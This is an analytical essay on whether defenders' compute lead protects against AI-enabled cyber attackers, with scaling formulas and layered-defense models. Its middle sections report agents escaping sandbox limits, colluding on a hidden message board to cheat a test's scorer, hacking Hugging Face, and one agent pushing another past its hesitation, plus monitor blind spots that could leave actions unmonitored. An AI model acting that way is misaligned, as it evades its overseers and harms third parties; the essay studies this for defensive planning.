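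The two sides were closer than their figures suggest because they agreed on what the number should measure. An attacker only has to match what a leader has already done. That is easier than advancing the frontier, since followers know the result is possible and can train a small model on a large one's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities using 3% of the training compute. A factor of 3 is therefore probably too low for predicting when an attacker will catch up. The newsletter's best estimate for *g*, counting all training, is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

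The table shows the delay in years for a rival with a seventh of the leader's training compute, an attacker with a thousandth, and a group limited to 10²³ operations.

| Source of the estimate | *g* | *M* = 7 | *M* = 1,000 | *M* = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study of pre-training | 3 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Epoch AI newsletter | 10 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
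| MIRI, best guess | 20 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Cheaper hardware shortens these delays for anyone with a fixed budget. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. With *g* at 3 and *M* at 1,000, this cuts the delay from 6.3 years to 5.1. The table may also overstate the leader's advantage over a rival state because, as Heim pointed out, a country with less compute can concentrate it on one training run.

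### Do better methods help small groups as much?

The formula assumes that a new method saves everyone the same proportion of compute, but some evidence suggests that the saving can grow with scale. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If such trends extend to the largest training runs, a few inventions that work best at large scale can explain most of the progress since 2012. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 of that gain depended on scale.

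If a small group benefited only from that remaining 2.6, *g* would be about 1.09, and an attacker with a thousandth of the leader's compute would need nearly 80 years to catch up. But this conclusion depends on extrapolating by five orders of magnitude from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and those experiments didn't test the effect of better data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason for caution, that researchers may have developed methods that suit large training runs because their budgets were growing.

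Small models have improved very quickly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by a factor of 50. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. By the end of the period, the major developers' most efficient model had reached that score with about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, which a group with a few hundred thousand dollars could easily afford.

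Much of this came from techniques that individual companies keep to themselves. Progress shared by all developers amounted to a factor of 7.5 from early 2023 to late 2024, or a bit more than 3 a year. Every major developer also got more out of its compute than the small ones did, with estimates ranging from 2.3 times as much for DeepSeek to 60 times as much for Microsoft. An attacker who gets a tenth as much out of each operation as the leader effectively has a tenth as much compute. For *M* = 1,000 and *g* = 6, that lengthens the delay from 3.9 years to 5.1.

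A group that trained its own model from scratch would probably be two to five years behind. A skilled state might be about a year behind.

### Why copying ends the head start

Few attackers would train their own model if they could download one almost as good. Open models were four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Efficiency alone could not bring a small group that close, because an attacker with a thousandth of the leader's compute would need a *g* of a billion to catch up in four months.

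The lag is short because attackers can use models that someone else has paid to train. It therefore depends on how far the best developer that publishes its models is behind the leader, not on the attacker's own training budget. With *g* at 6, one would expect a developer with a little over half the leader's compute to be four months behind.

The four-month lag is in general capability, so open models may match the leaders on a particular dangerous skill sooner or later than that. If someone stole the leader's newest model, there would be no lag. The lag could grow if the publishers of the strongest open models kept their next models private, though the models they had already released would stay in circulation.

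Defenders keep a small lead in quality. By the time attackers can download a model as good as today's best, the leading developers will have a better one because of the performance effect. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. But four months is very little time to find out what a model can do, build a defense and get it to everyone who needs it.

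### Running more copies

When both sides have the same model, the side with more chips can still run more copies of it, and run them for longer. This inference margin doesn't shrink the way the training margin does. If the defenders have *D* chips, the attacker has *A*, and each copy needs *c*, then the defenders can run *D*/*c* copies and the attacker *A*/*c*. The ratio between them is *D*/*A*, whatever the value of *c*. If a programmer finds a way to run the model on half the chips, both sides can run twice as many copies.

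The number of copies each side can run still changes, and for some attacks that number matters more than the ratio. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slow end of that range, a group whose 57 chips run seven copies today could run 63 next year. If 50 copies are enough to attack a power grid but seven are not, the group could become able to attack one within a year, even if the ratio stays constant.

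The inference margin has been growing against an opponent with a fixed budget. The world's AI compute has increased 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), while a fixed budget buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year as the year before. A group that spends the same amount every year therefore falls behind by a factor of about 2.5 annually, as long as companies keep building data centers at this rate. Counting in H100-equivalents may understate the trend, because newer chips also have better memory and faster connections. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold.

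Against criminals and terrorists, the training margin gives defenders a lead of about four months, and the inference margin is still much larger. If defenders used 1% of the 14 million American H100-equivalents, they could run about 250 copies of a model for every copy that the $10 million group runs. Against a hundred such groups combined, the ratio would fall to about 2.5 to 1.

A state that steals the leader's best model is in a much stronger position. The defenders then have no lead in quality, and their inference margin is only between 5 and 10, or less if the state also rents chips abroad. An escaped AI system is like the criminal group while it runs on rented chips, and like the state if it controls a large developer's data centers. It might also be the leader's best model, in which case the defenders wouldn't have a four-month lead over it either.

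Even the largest of these margins consists mostly of chips that are already in use. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to process them. Setting aside 1% of American compute for defense would take about 140,000 H100-equivalents away from other work, much of it for paying customers.

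## Do defenders control the compute counted as theirs?

Defenders mostly don't control the compute counted as theirs. Private companies own most of the advanced chips in friendly countries and use them for their own products, so a government that needed those chips in an emergency would have to rent them or order the companies to provide them. The companies don't fully control their chips either. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's machines attacked another company, and OpenAI didn't begin to stop them until more than a week later.

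### What a government can order

Governments own a smaller share of AI compute than they used to. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, companies' share of the computing power in large clusters rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. Everyone other than China and the five big American owners, including every other government, now holds about a fifth of AI compute in total.

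The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the US government's main legal tool for directing private industry in an emergency. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* explains that a president can use it to make companies accept contracts essential to national defense and prioritize those contracts over other work. A cloud provider would presumably have to run the government's jobs before other customers' jobs. The government has to pay, and the company can challenge the order in court. The Act doesn't normally allow the government to seize a company or dictate every detail of a product's design. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

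The government could afford to rent 1% of American compute, or 140,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $200 million a month at $2 per chip per hour. Getting a suitable model to run on those chips may be harder. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to allow unconditional military use of its Claude models, and President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using the company's tools, which left the government with fewer models than before. According to Business Today, Trump could in theory have used the Defense Production Act to put the government first in line for Claude. But an order to remove the model's safeguards would almost certainly have led to a major court battle, because presidents have generally used the Act to increase production, not to change how software works.

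Presidents have interpreted the Act broadly in other ways. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that administrations of both parties have used it to subsidize favored industries under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that Trump issued two determinations under the Act in April 2026, covering the electricity grid and large energy projects. Data centers need both, but neither determination gives the government a claim on the chips inside them.

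Emergency powers can also reduce defenders' compute. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October 2026 order that authorizes an electricity distributor to direct "large-load customers" to back-up power if necessary. If hackers attacked the grid, a similar order could cut the compute available for the response, at least in data centers whose generators can't carry the full load.

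Other recent American arrangements with AI developers are voluntary. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to submit their models for government review 30 days before release. An earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. In September, Trump signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as legally unenforceable, and its promises about controls and auditors don't require companies to provide any chips for defense. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of compute, did not sign.

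### From millions of chips to thousands

OpenAI's response to the July attack gives a rough idea of how much compute a company uses for defense when it has an urgent reason. Experts estimated that the compute OpenAI needed to work out what its agents had done cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). At $2 per H100-hour, that pays for about 2,800 to 10,400 H100s for a month, or 0.2% to 0.6% of the 1.7 million in OpenAI's data centers.

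This is 5 to 18 times as many chips as a criminal group with $10 million a year can keep running. On paper, the American margin over the same group is about 25,000. OpenAI wasn't fighting such a group, and in a larger emergency other companies could have contributed chips. But almost all of the difference between 25,000 and 18 comes from *s*, the share of compute that its owners use for defense. If defenders need 50 units of compute to offset each of the attacker's, they are safe with a margin of 25,000 but not with one of 18.

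Preparing the chips also takes time. After the attack, OpenAI set stricter security standards for the systems it uses to train and test its strongest models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August engineers still had to move a significant number of jobs to upgraded systems. A government that borrowed chips to run a powerful model would have to do the same kind of work on machines it knows less well.

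### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models ran as agents that were supposed to work without internet access or contact with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents had already found ways around both restrictions during training in May and June. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Their repairs happened to erase the agents' messages, and the tests resumed.

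By July 8 the agents were exchanging messages again. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. These numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the agents, and the company began stopping the tests.

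No human had told the agents to attack anyone, and they don't seem to have wanted power for its own sake. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the test's scoring system worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI found that one of the main model's training runs had reinforced elaborate cheating, which may have contributed to the attack. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to fool.

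These agents were rogue systems running on chips that anyone would count as the defenders'. If each of the 700 had needed eight H100s, they would have used 5,600, ten times as many as the $10 million group can rent. The real number is probably much lower because many agents can share the same chips. But according to OpenAI, the message board let the agents pool work and computing power from separate tests and do far more than any one of them could have done alone.

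Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the week of July 7 to 13. The investigators took no payment and read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the intrusion spread. Most of what is known about events before and after that week, including how OpenAI caught the agents, comes from OpenAI.

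### When compute changes sides

A rogue system on the defenders' own machines shrinks the margin from both sides. If the margin is *M* and a share *x* of the defenders' compute starts working against them, the margin falls to

(1 − *x*)*M* / (1 + *xM*).

The table applies this to a rival state, to the $10 million group, and to the same group if defenders owned a hundred times as many chips as they do now.

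| Share that changes sides | *M* = 7 | *M* = 25,000 | *M* = 2,500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 25,000 | 2,500,000 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 961 | 999 |
| 1% | 6.5 | 99 | 99 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

For a large *M*, the result is close to (1 − *x*)/*x*, which doesn't depend on *M*. If 1% of the compute changes sides, the margin can't exceed 99, however many chips the defenders buy. If the rogue system uses all its compute for the attack and the defenders put only 1% of their remaining chips into defense, the two sides would be using about the same amount of compute.

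How much compute defenders control depends heavily on how many copies of a model could go wrong at once. Suppose defenders run 10,000 copies, each with a 1% chance of turning against them. If the failures are independent, about 100 copies will fail, and the chance of 200 or more failing is negligible. But copies of one model have the same parameters, so a flaw from training is in all of them. In the extreme case, the average number of failures is still 100, but there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 copies fail together and a 99% chance that none do.

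The July attack falls somewhere between these cases. One internal model carried out most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for about 5% of the activity. Over 40% of the agents on the message board did not join the attack, so the copies didn't all behave alike, but they did influence one another. One agent reasoned that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused, and another then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could manipulate each other, because they did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. A flaw that starts in a few copies could spread this way.

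The July attack involved an experimental model with most of its safeguards off, so it is weaker evidence about the ordinary products a defender would probably use to protect a hospital. But some defensive work requires relaxing some of the safeguards that make a model safe to use. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the records of the attack, it first turned to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Both refused because the records contained real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

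### Different models and faster shutdowns

Hugging Face finished its analysis by switching to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The two models that refused came from the same developer and refused for the same reason, so having both was hardly better than having one.

Using several models also limits the damage if one of them turns against its owners. Suppose defenders divide their compute equally among four models, each with an independent 1% chance of failing completely. The chance that at least one fails is almost 4%, but the chance of losing half the compute or more falls from 1% with a single model to about 0.06%. If one model fails, the other three have three times its compute. That is enough to contain it only if the offense-defense ratio is below 3 and defenders devote nearly all the remaining compute to the task.

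Real models are less independent than this. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack, though another model led it. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and a model trained on another's answers may pick up its faults. Models from different companies are probably a better safeguard than several from one company, but nobody knows by how much.

The owner of a data center can also switch off what runs there, which it can't do to a terrorist's rented chips. OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the parameters of the model responsible, but it was slow to act, doing so eleven days after the message board reappeared. Under the rules it announced in August, automated monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Help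 Net Security reports that this takes extra compute equal to 20% of the inference compute that OpenAI monitors. A company with a fixed number of chips would therefore need to use about one in six of them for monitoring.

An hour would be a great improvement on eleven days, but it is counted only from when a monitor notices something. METR and Redwood announced in October 2026 that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

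AI monitors can share flaws with the agents they watch. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defense against other models. That would let monitoring keep up as the number of agents grows, but a monitor with the same flaw as an attacking agent may overlook the attack or help with it. A rival company's model would be a more independent monitor, but developers may not want to give a competitor's product access to everything their own models do.

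### Pauses for safety

Switching off a dangerous model also takes it away from defenders. Right after the July 2026 attack, OpenAI stopped running its strongest models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Cyber defenders most need a strong model for those jobs. In August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused one form of training for two weeks on models it planned to release.

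OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company restarted training and internal use of its most advanced models on October 1, after eleven days. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23.

Eleven days is about 9% of the four months by which the best closed models led the open ones in May. Adding the two weeks in August brings the total to about a fifth. The pauses probably reduced OpenAI's lead by less than that, because research and work on products for customers continued in August. Hospitals and banks that used OpenAI's released models to protect themselves could presumably continue.

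A pause in running the strongest models could do more harm than a pause in training them, because developers are likely to pause after something has gone wrong, when other organizations may urgently need help. Someone attacking with a downloaded model has no reason to pause. During the pause, defenders have to use their second-best model, which may be no better than the attacker's.

Governments can also cut off access to AI models. American export controls kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026, until Anthropic restored it with a filter that blocks one technique for finding software flaws. While it was offline, GLM 5.2 was the highest-scoring available model on some benchmarks, according to Tom's Hardware.

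But pauses don't have to stop all defensive work. OpenAI used the one in September to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. In August, OpenAI had moved safety research to secure systems ahead of other jobs. A developer could prepare for the next pause by keeping some secure machines ready so that trusted staff can continue to run the best model. This wouldn't help if the staff have good reason to fear the model itself. They would then need another company's model, which they couldn't use if all the leading developers had agreed to pause together.

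The investigators from METR and Redwood can't say how often such choices will arise. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of them says they personally think the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

### Who protects people from the defenders?

If a government could direct most of a country's compute at an hour's notice, and the models always did what it asked, it would have an overwhelming margin over terrorists, but also over its own citizens and most other countries. A state can be a rogue actor too, and the condition *s* × *M* > *k* is the same whether the side with more chips is protecting people or oppressing them.

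Compute is already so concentrated that defenders could lose their advantage if they lost control of a few companies' data centers. Google owns about a quarter of the world's compute. If a rogue system or a corrupt insider took over its data centers, all other owners combined would have only about three times as much compute as the attacker. A single group that gained control of the five largest American companies' compute would have about 2.4 times as much as everyone else combined.

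Emergency powers could make that easier. Grabow complains that the Defense Production Act's definition of national defense keeps expanding, and a president might use a power meant for AI attacks in an ordinary political dispute. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms slows defense if the government's request is reasonable, but protects the public if it isn't. A very large lead in compute could also frighten rival states into the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and the leading country might lose some of its data centers.

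Treating a larger compute lead as more safety gives governments a new reason to favor the biggest chip owners. Supporters of superiority can correctly reply that compute would be concentrated anyway, because companies bought these chips to make money, and that denial keeps chips from even more people than superiority does. Concentration is therefore a problem with both policies.

Defense against small groups doesn't require control of all the compute. A law could give the government a temporary claim on 1% of American chips, subject to court review. That would be about 250 times what the $10 million group can rent. Such a limited claim wouldn't work against a rival state, because defenders have only 7 times its compute and can spare little of it. The danger of concentrated power is therefore greatest in defending against a rival state, where the government would need control of much more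 of the compute.

Defenders can also share what they produce with people who own no chips. When a company fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the new version is safer, and the company gains no power over them. Publishing a vaccine design likewise helps people without giving the developer power over them. But systems that read private messages to detect manipulation, or that search for secret AI projects, do give their operators power over other people. A government could give more compute to software fixes and vaccine design without much risk, but would need much stricter rules for these monitoring systems.

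Finally, several independent owners can watch one another. If each has its own chips and models, the others can resist one that abuses its power, much as Karnofsky hopes cautious developers can together contain a reckless one. Having separate models also protects against a flaw in any single model. But joint action is slower, because several companies or governments have to agree first. Outside auditors could help them trust each other, but auditors can't do much to restrain a company that chooses what they see, and OpenAI decided which week METR and Redwood would examine in July.

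## In theory, does scaling up AI favor the attacker or the defender in cyber security?

In theory, scaling up AI can favor either side in cyber security. It favors defenders if they can find most of the flaws in their software, or if an attacker has to get through many independent layers of protection. It favors attackers if the supply of flaws is practically endless, or if defenders have to divide their compute among many different systems while an attacker concentrates on one. Defenders can make up for these disadvantages with enough extra compute, but they may need about ten times as much as the attacker or more than ten thousand times as much, depending mostly on how many different systems they have to examine.

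### When both sides look for more flaws

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Its cyber example is the zero-day, a software flaw that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users don't. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows.

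Suppose a piece of software has *V* flaws. Attackers make enough effort to find *A* of them and defenders make enough to find *D*, and each side finds its flaws at random. Defenders will then also find a share *D*/*V* of the attackers' flaws. Once they have repaired those, the attackers have on average

*A* × (1 − *D*/*V*)

zero-days left. If the software has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 10, the attackers keep 9.9 of theirs. If each side finds 500, they keep 250. But if each side finds 900, they keep only 90, and if each finds all 1,000, they keep none. Growth on both sides helps the attackers at first and the defenders later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

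The offense-defense ratio *k* therefore changes with the level of investment. To expect one zero-day, attackers have to find *V*/(*V* − *D*) flaws. Dividing *D* by this number gives the compute margin at which they can expect exactly one:

*k* = *D*(*V* − *D*)/*V*.

For software with 1,000 flaws, it takes these values.

| Flaws defenders find | Flaws attackers must find to keep one | *k* |
|---|---|---|
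| 10 | 1.01 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 90 |
| 500 | 2 | 250 |
| 900 | 10 | 90 |
| 990 | 100 | 9.9 |
| 999 | 1,000 | 1 |

*k* peaks at *V*/4. With 1,000 flaws, the peak is 250, so attackers can never expect even one zero-day against a defender whose margin is above that. With 100,000 flaws, the peak is 25,000, which is the entire American margin over a criminal group that spends $10 million a year.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land invasions. France's Maginot Line covered only part of its eastern border, and Germany invaded through the uncovered part in the Second World War. A wall along the whole border would have cost more but been far more useful per mile. Growth eventually favors defenders in such cases because they can cover every point of attack, and an attack fails at any point they have fully covered.

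Missiles fired at a warship probably don't follow this pattern. If the ship fires a fixed number of interceptors at each missile, the same share of missiles gets through however many are fired, so ten times as many missiles means ten times as many hits. The crew can't prevent this by surrounding the ship with a solid wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

Whether software is more like the border or the warship depends on how many flaws it has. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that developers add no new flaws during the search, that finding flaws doesn't get harder as the search goes on, and that what one side finds is independent of what the other finds. Relaxing the last two assumptions doesn't change the basic pattern. But if developers add flaws faster than defenders can find them, defenders never reach the lower half of the table. The model also has only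 one round, so it leaves out the time defenders need to get a repair installed.

CNAS describes most modern software as "dense" with vulnerabilities, meaning that nobody can realistically find and fix them all. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) discusses how software flaws could also be dense in the mathematical sense. Fractions are an example, because there is always another fraction between any two, so nobody can work through them all. If software flaws are similar, defenders will have to settle for CNAS's suggested goal of removing the most critical flaws and hoping that attackers can't easily find the rest.

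### Adding layers of defense

An attacker who has found a flaw may still have to get past passwords, firewalls, intrusion alarms and restricted permissions. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out how well such layers hold up against very large numbers of attacks. Each of *n* layers fails against a given attack with probability *p*. If the layers fail independently, one attack gets through all of them with probability *p*ⁿ, and at least one of *N* independent attacks succeeds with probability

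*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ.

When *L* is small, it is close to *N* × *p*ⁿ. Doubling the number of attacks then doubles *L*, but adding one layer multiplies it by *p*. In one of Lohn's examples, each layer fails 43% of the time. Ten of these weak layers still keep the chance of a breach at 0.1% against five attacks. Keeping it there against five million attacks takes 27 layers, so the defenders need less than three times as many layers to withstand a million times as many attacks. If each layer costs about the same and compute can buy them, *k* keeps shrinking as both sides grow.

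Only attacks that differ from one another count toward *N*. A computer worm may try the same trick on a target thousands of times, but a target that withstands it once will usually keep withstanding it. AI could change this by inventing a new approach for each attempt. By 2018, according to CNAS, up to 94% of the malicious programs that defenders discovered could already rewrite their own code. But a program can change its code to fool a virus scanner and still break in the same way.

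Lohn also models layers that only delay an attacker until someone notices the intrusion. If defenders detect intruders at rate *λ* and a layer takes time *τ* to break, the attacker's chance of getting past it unnoticed is *e* to the power −*λτ*. AI that makes both sides ten times faster leaves *λτ* unchanged, though the attacker can make more attempts in the same time. When *λτ* is 1, about 20 layers are enough against millions of attacks. If attackers become twice as fast and defenders don't, *λτ* falls to 0.5 and defenders need about 40 layers.

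Being faster than the opponent therefore matters more than speeding up one's own work. Defenders have some advantages because they can slow down everyone on their network. They can require a person to approve risky actions, limit the speed of file transfers, or lock an account after several wrong passwords. Some parts of an attack are also hard to speed up. An AI can write a fraudulent email in seconds but still has to wait for somebody to open it.

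### Attackers who learn

So far, an attacker has gained nothing from a failed attempt. Lohn then considers attackers who learn, so that a layer they have broken stays broken for them until the defenders detect them and repair everything. If there are 15 layers and each takes 20 tries on average, an attacker who has to beat them all in a single attempt would need 20¹⁵ tries, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, while one who can beat them one at a time needs only 300, of which 285 fail.

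The defenders' main hope is then to notice one of those 285 failures. Let *d* be the chance of detecting each failed try and *m* the average number of failed tries, which is *n*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If there are *N* separate attackers, Lohn's formula for the probability that at least one gets through all the layers undetected is

*L* = 1 − (1 − (1 − *d*)ᵐ)ᴺ.

Lohn works this out for 100,000 attackers and a detection rate of 5%. Each attacker has a 0.95²⁸⁵ chance of getting through, or about 1 in 2 million, so the probability of at least one breach is 4.4%. If the defenders double the number of layers from 15 to 30, the probability of a breach falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which Lohn rounds to 10⁻⁸.

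These figures are too favorable to the defenders, because the formula assumes every attacker fails the average number of times. Some of the 100,000 attackers will fail less often, and only one has to get through. On each try, an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking the layer and a 4.75% chance of failing and alerting the defenders. That gives the attacker about a 51% chance of breaking each layer before alerting anyone, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of breaking all 15. On average, four or five of the 100,000 attackers would get through, and the probability of at least one breach is 99%.

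Lohn's general conclusion still holds after this correction, because each additional layer still stops about half of the attackers who reach it. Defenders need 22 layers instead of 15 to bring the probability below 5%, and with 30 layers it is 0.02%. Doubling the detection rate with the original 15 layers brings the probability to about 1%.

But this steepness can also work against defenders. If attackers with better AI halve the detection rate from 5% to 2.5%, the probability of a breach through 30 layers rises from 0.02% to 58%. CNAS gives a reason to think they might. Human attackers often stay in contact with the network they have broken into to direct the next steps, and this traffic can give them away. When Russian hackers compromised SolarWinds software, investigators worked out the extent of the breach partly by identifying such messages. An AI system that can carry on by itself inside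 a network would have little need to send any.

Lohn assumes that attackers don't tell each other which layers they have broken, since defenders might be listening. That is plausible for rival criminals but not for 100,000 copies of a model controlled by one group. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 pooled their work on a message board. If copies share what they learn, a layer that one copy breaks is open to all the others. Catching a single copy then does little to set the group back, unless defenders also repair the layers that the rest have broken. Lohn leaves out one effect that helps defenders. When they change a password after catching one attacker, the old password stops working for every other attacker who has stolen it.

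### Where more layers don't help

The formula for independent layers fails if a single flaw defeats all of them. Every layer in a company's network may trust the same administrator account, so that someone who steals its password can switch off the alarms and open the firewall. If each attack has a one-in-a-million chance of finding such a shortcut, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a million independent attacks will succeed, however many layers the company has. To lower that chance, defenders have to remove the shortcut, perhaps by putting different administrators in charge of some layers or buying them from different suppliers.

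Many targets also have few layers of defense to begin with. Lohn mentions websites that take requests directly from the public, where a firewall and a check on what users type may be all that protects the database. If each of two layers fails 43% of the time, there is an 87% chance that at least one of ten independent attacks gets through. Attackers can look for targets like this and ignore the well-protected ones.

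Defenders also can't always add layers by spending more, because each layer may slow down the work the system exists to do, annoy its users, or cost money to maintain. For example, a rule that a manager must approve every large payment uses the manager's time, which more chips can't increase. Compute helps more with existing layers. Companies often set their alarms to ignore mildly suspicious behavior because their staff can't investigate every false alarm. If AI can do most of the investigating, companies can make the alarms more sensitive, which raises the detection rate without adding a layer.

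### One target among a thousand

In the CNAS study, Caleb Withers gives a different reason AI might come to favor attackers. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, so a company can install it everywhere. The most capable AI models cost far more, especially when they run for hours at a time. A company may not be able to afford to run them across its whole attack surface, while an attacker can afford to run them on the small part that looks most promising. Defenders who rely on human experts already have this problem.

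Suppose 1,000 companies each run a different system, all equally exposed, and one attacker has 1,000 chip-hours. The attacker picks one system and spends all 1,000 hours looking for a way in. The defenders don't know which system the attacker picked, so they need a million chip-hours to examine every system as thoroughly, which is 1,000 times the attacker's compute. If they have only 100 times the attacker's compute, they can spend 100 hours on each system, a tenth of what the attacker spends on its target.

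If defenders put 1% of American compute into this work, they would have 250 times as much as the $10 million group. Divided among the 1,000 systems, that would give each one a quarter of the compute the group could use against a single system. Defenders would need 4% of American compute to match the group on every system. They would need 40% for 10,000 different systems, and for 100,000 they would need four times as much compute as the country has.

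More attackers don't necessarily increase the margin defenders need. If ten attackers of the same size choose ten different systems, the defenders' million hours are still enough to match each of them, so defenders need only 100 times the attackers' combined hours. If all ten work together on one system, defenders have to examine every system ten times as thoroughly, and they again need 1,000 times the attackers' combined hours.

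The margin defenders need depends mostly on how many of the systems are different. If all 1,000 companies run the same program, the defenders can examine it once and send everybody the repair, so they match the attacker with a margin of 1. Real companies share operating systems and common software, but they have their own settings, passwords and in-house programs. A lead in compute should therefore protect widely used software much better than it protects any particular company's network.

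The defenders' work also lasts longer than the example suggests, because they don't need to re-examine a program until someone changes it or a better model becomes available. But better models appear often, and developers charge tens of dollars per million output tokens for their most advanced ones, according to CNAS. As prices fall, defenders can soon afford to run last year's best model on every program, but by then a well-funded attacker will be running a newer model on a single target.

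Withers thinks there is a strong case that AI has helped defenders so far, because it can watch large networks day and night and respond as fast as an automated attack. Defenders can also pool what they know about attacks, which attackers, who have to work in secret, often can't. Withers doesn't conclude that attackers will win. He gives their possible advantages more space because a shift in their favor would be so destabilizing, and says the evidence for it isn't necessarily stronger. How much the cost of running models will matter depends on whether the best future tools keep improving with longer runs, which nobody knows yet.

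### What a hundredfold lead can find

Defenders may need less or more effort than the attacker, depending on how quickly a search runs out of flaws. Böhme and Falk (2020) studied this in *Fuzzing*. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of randomly generated inputs to try to make it crash. By 2020, Google had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser this way, using more than 25,000 machines to test Chrome and other software.

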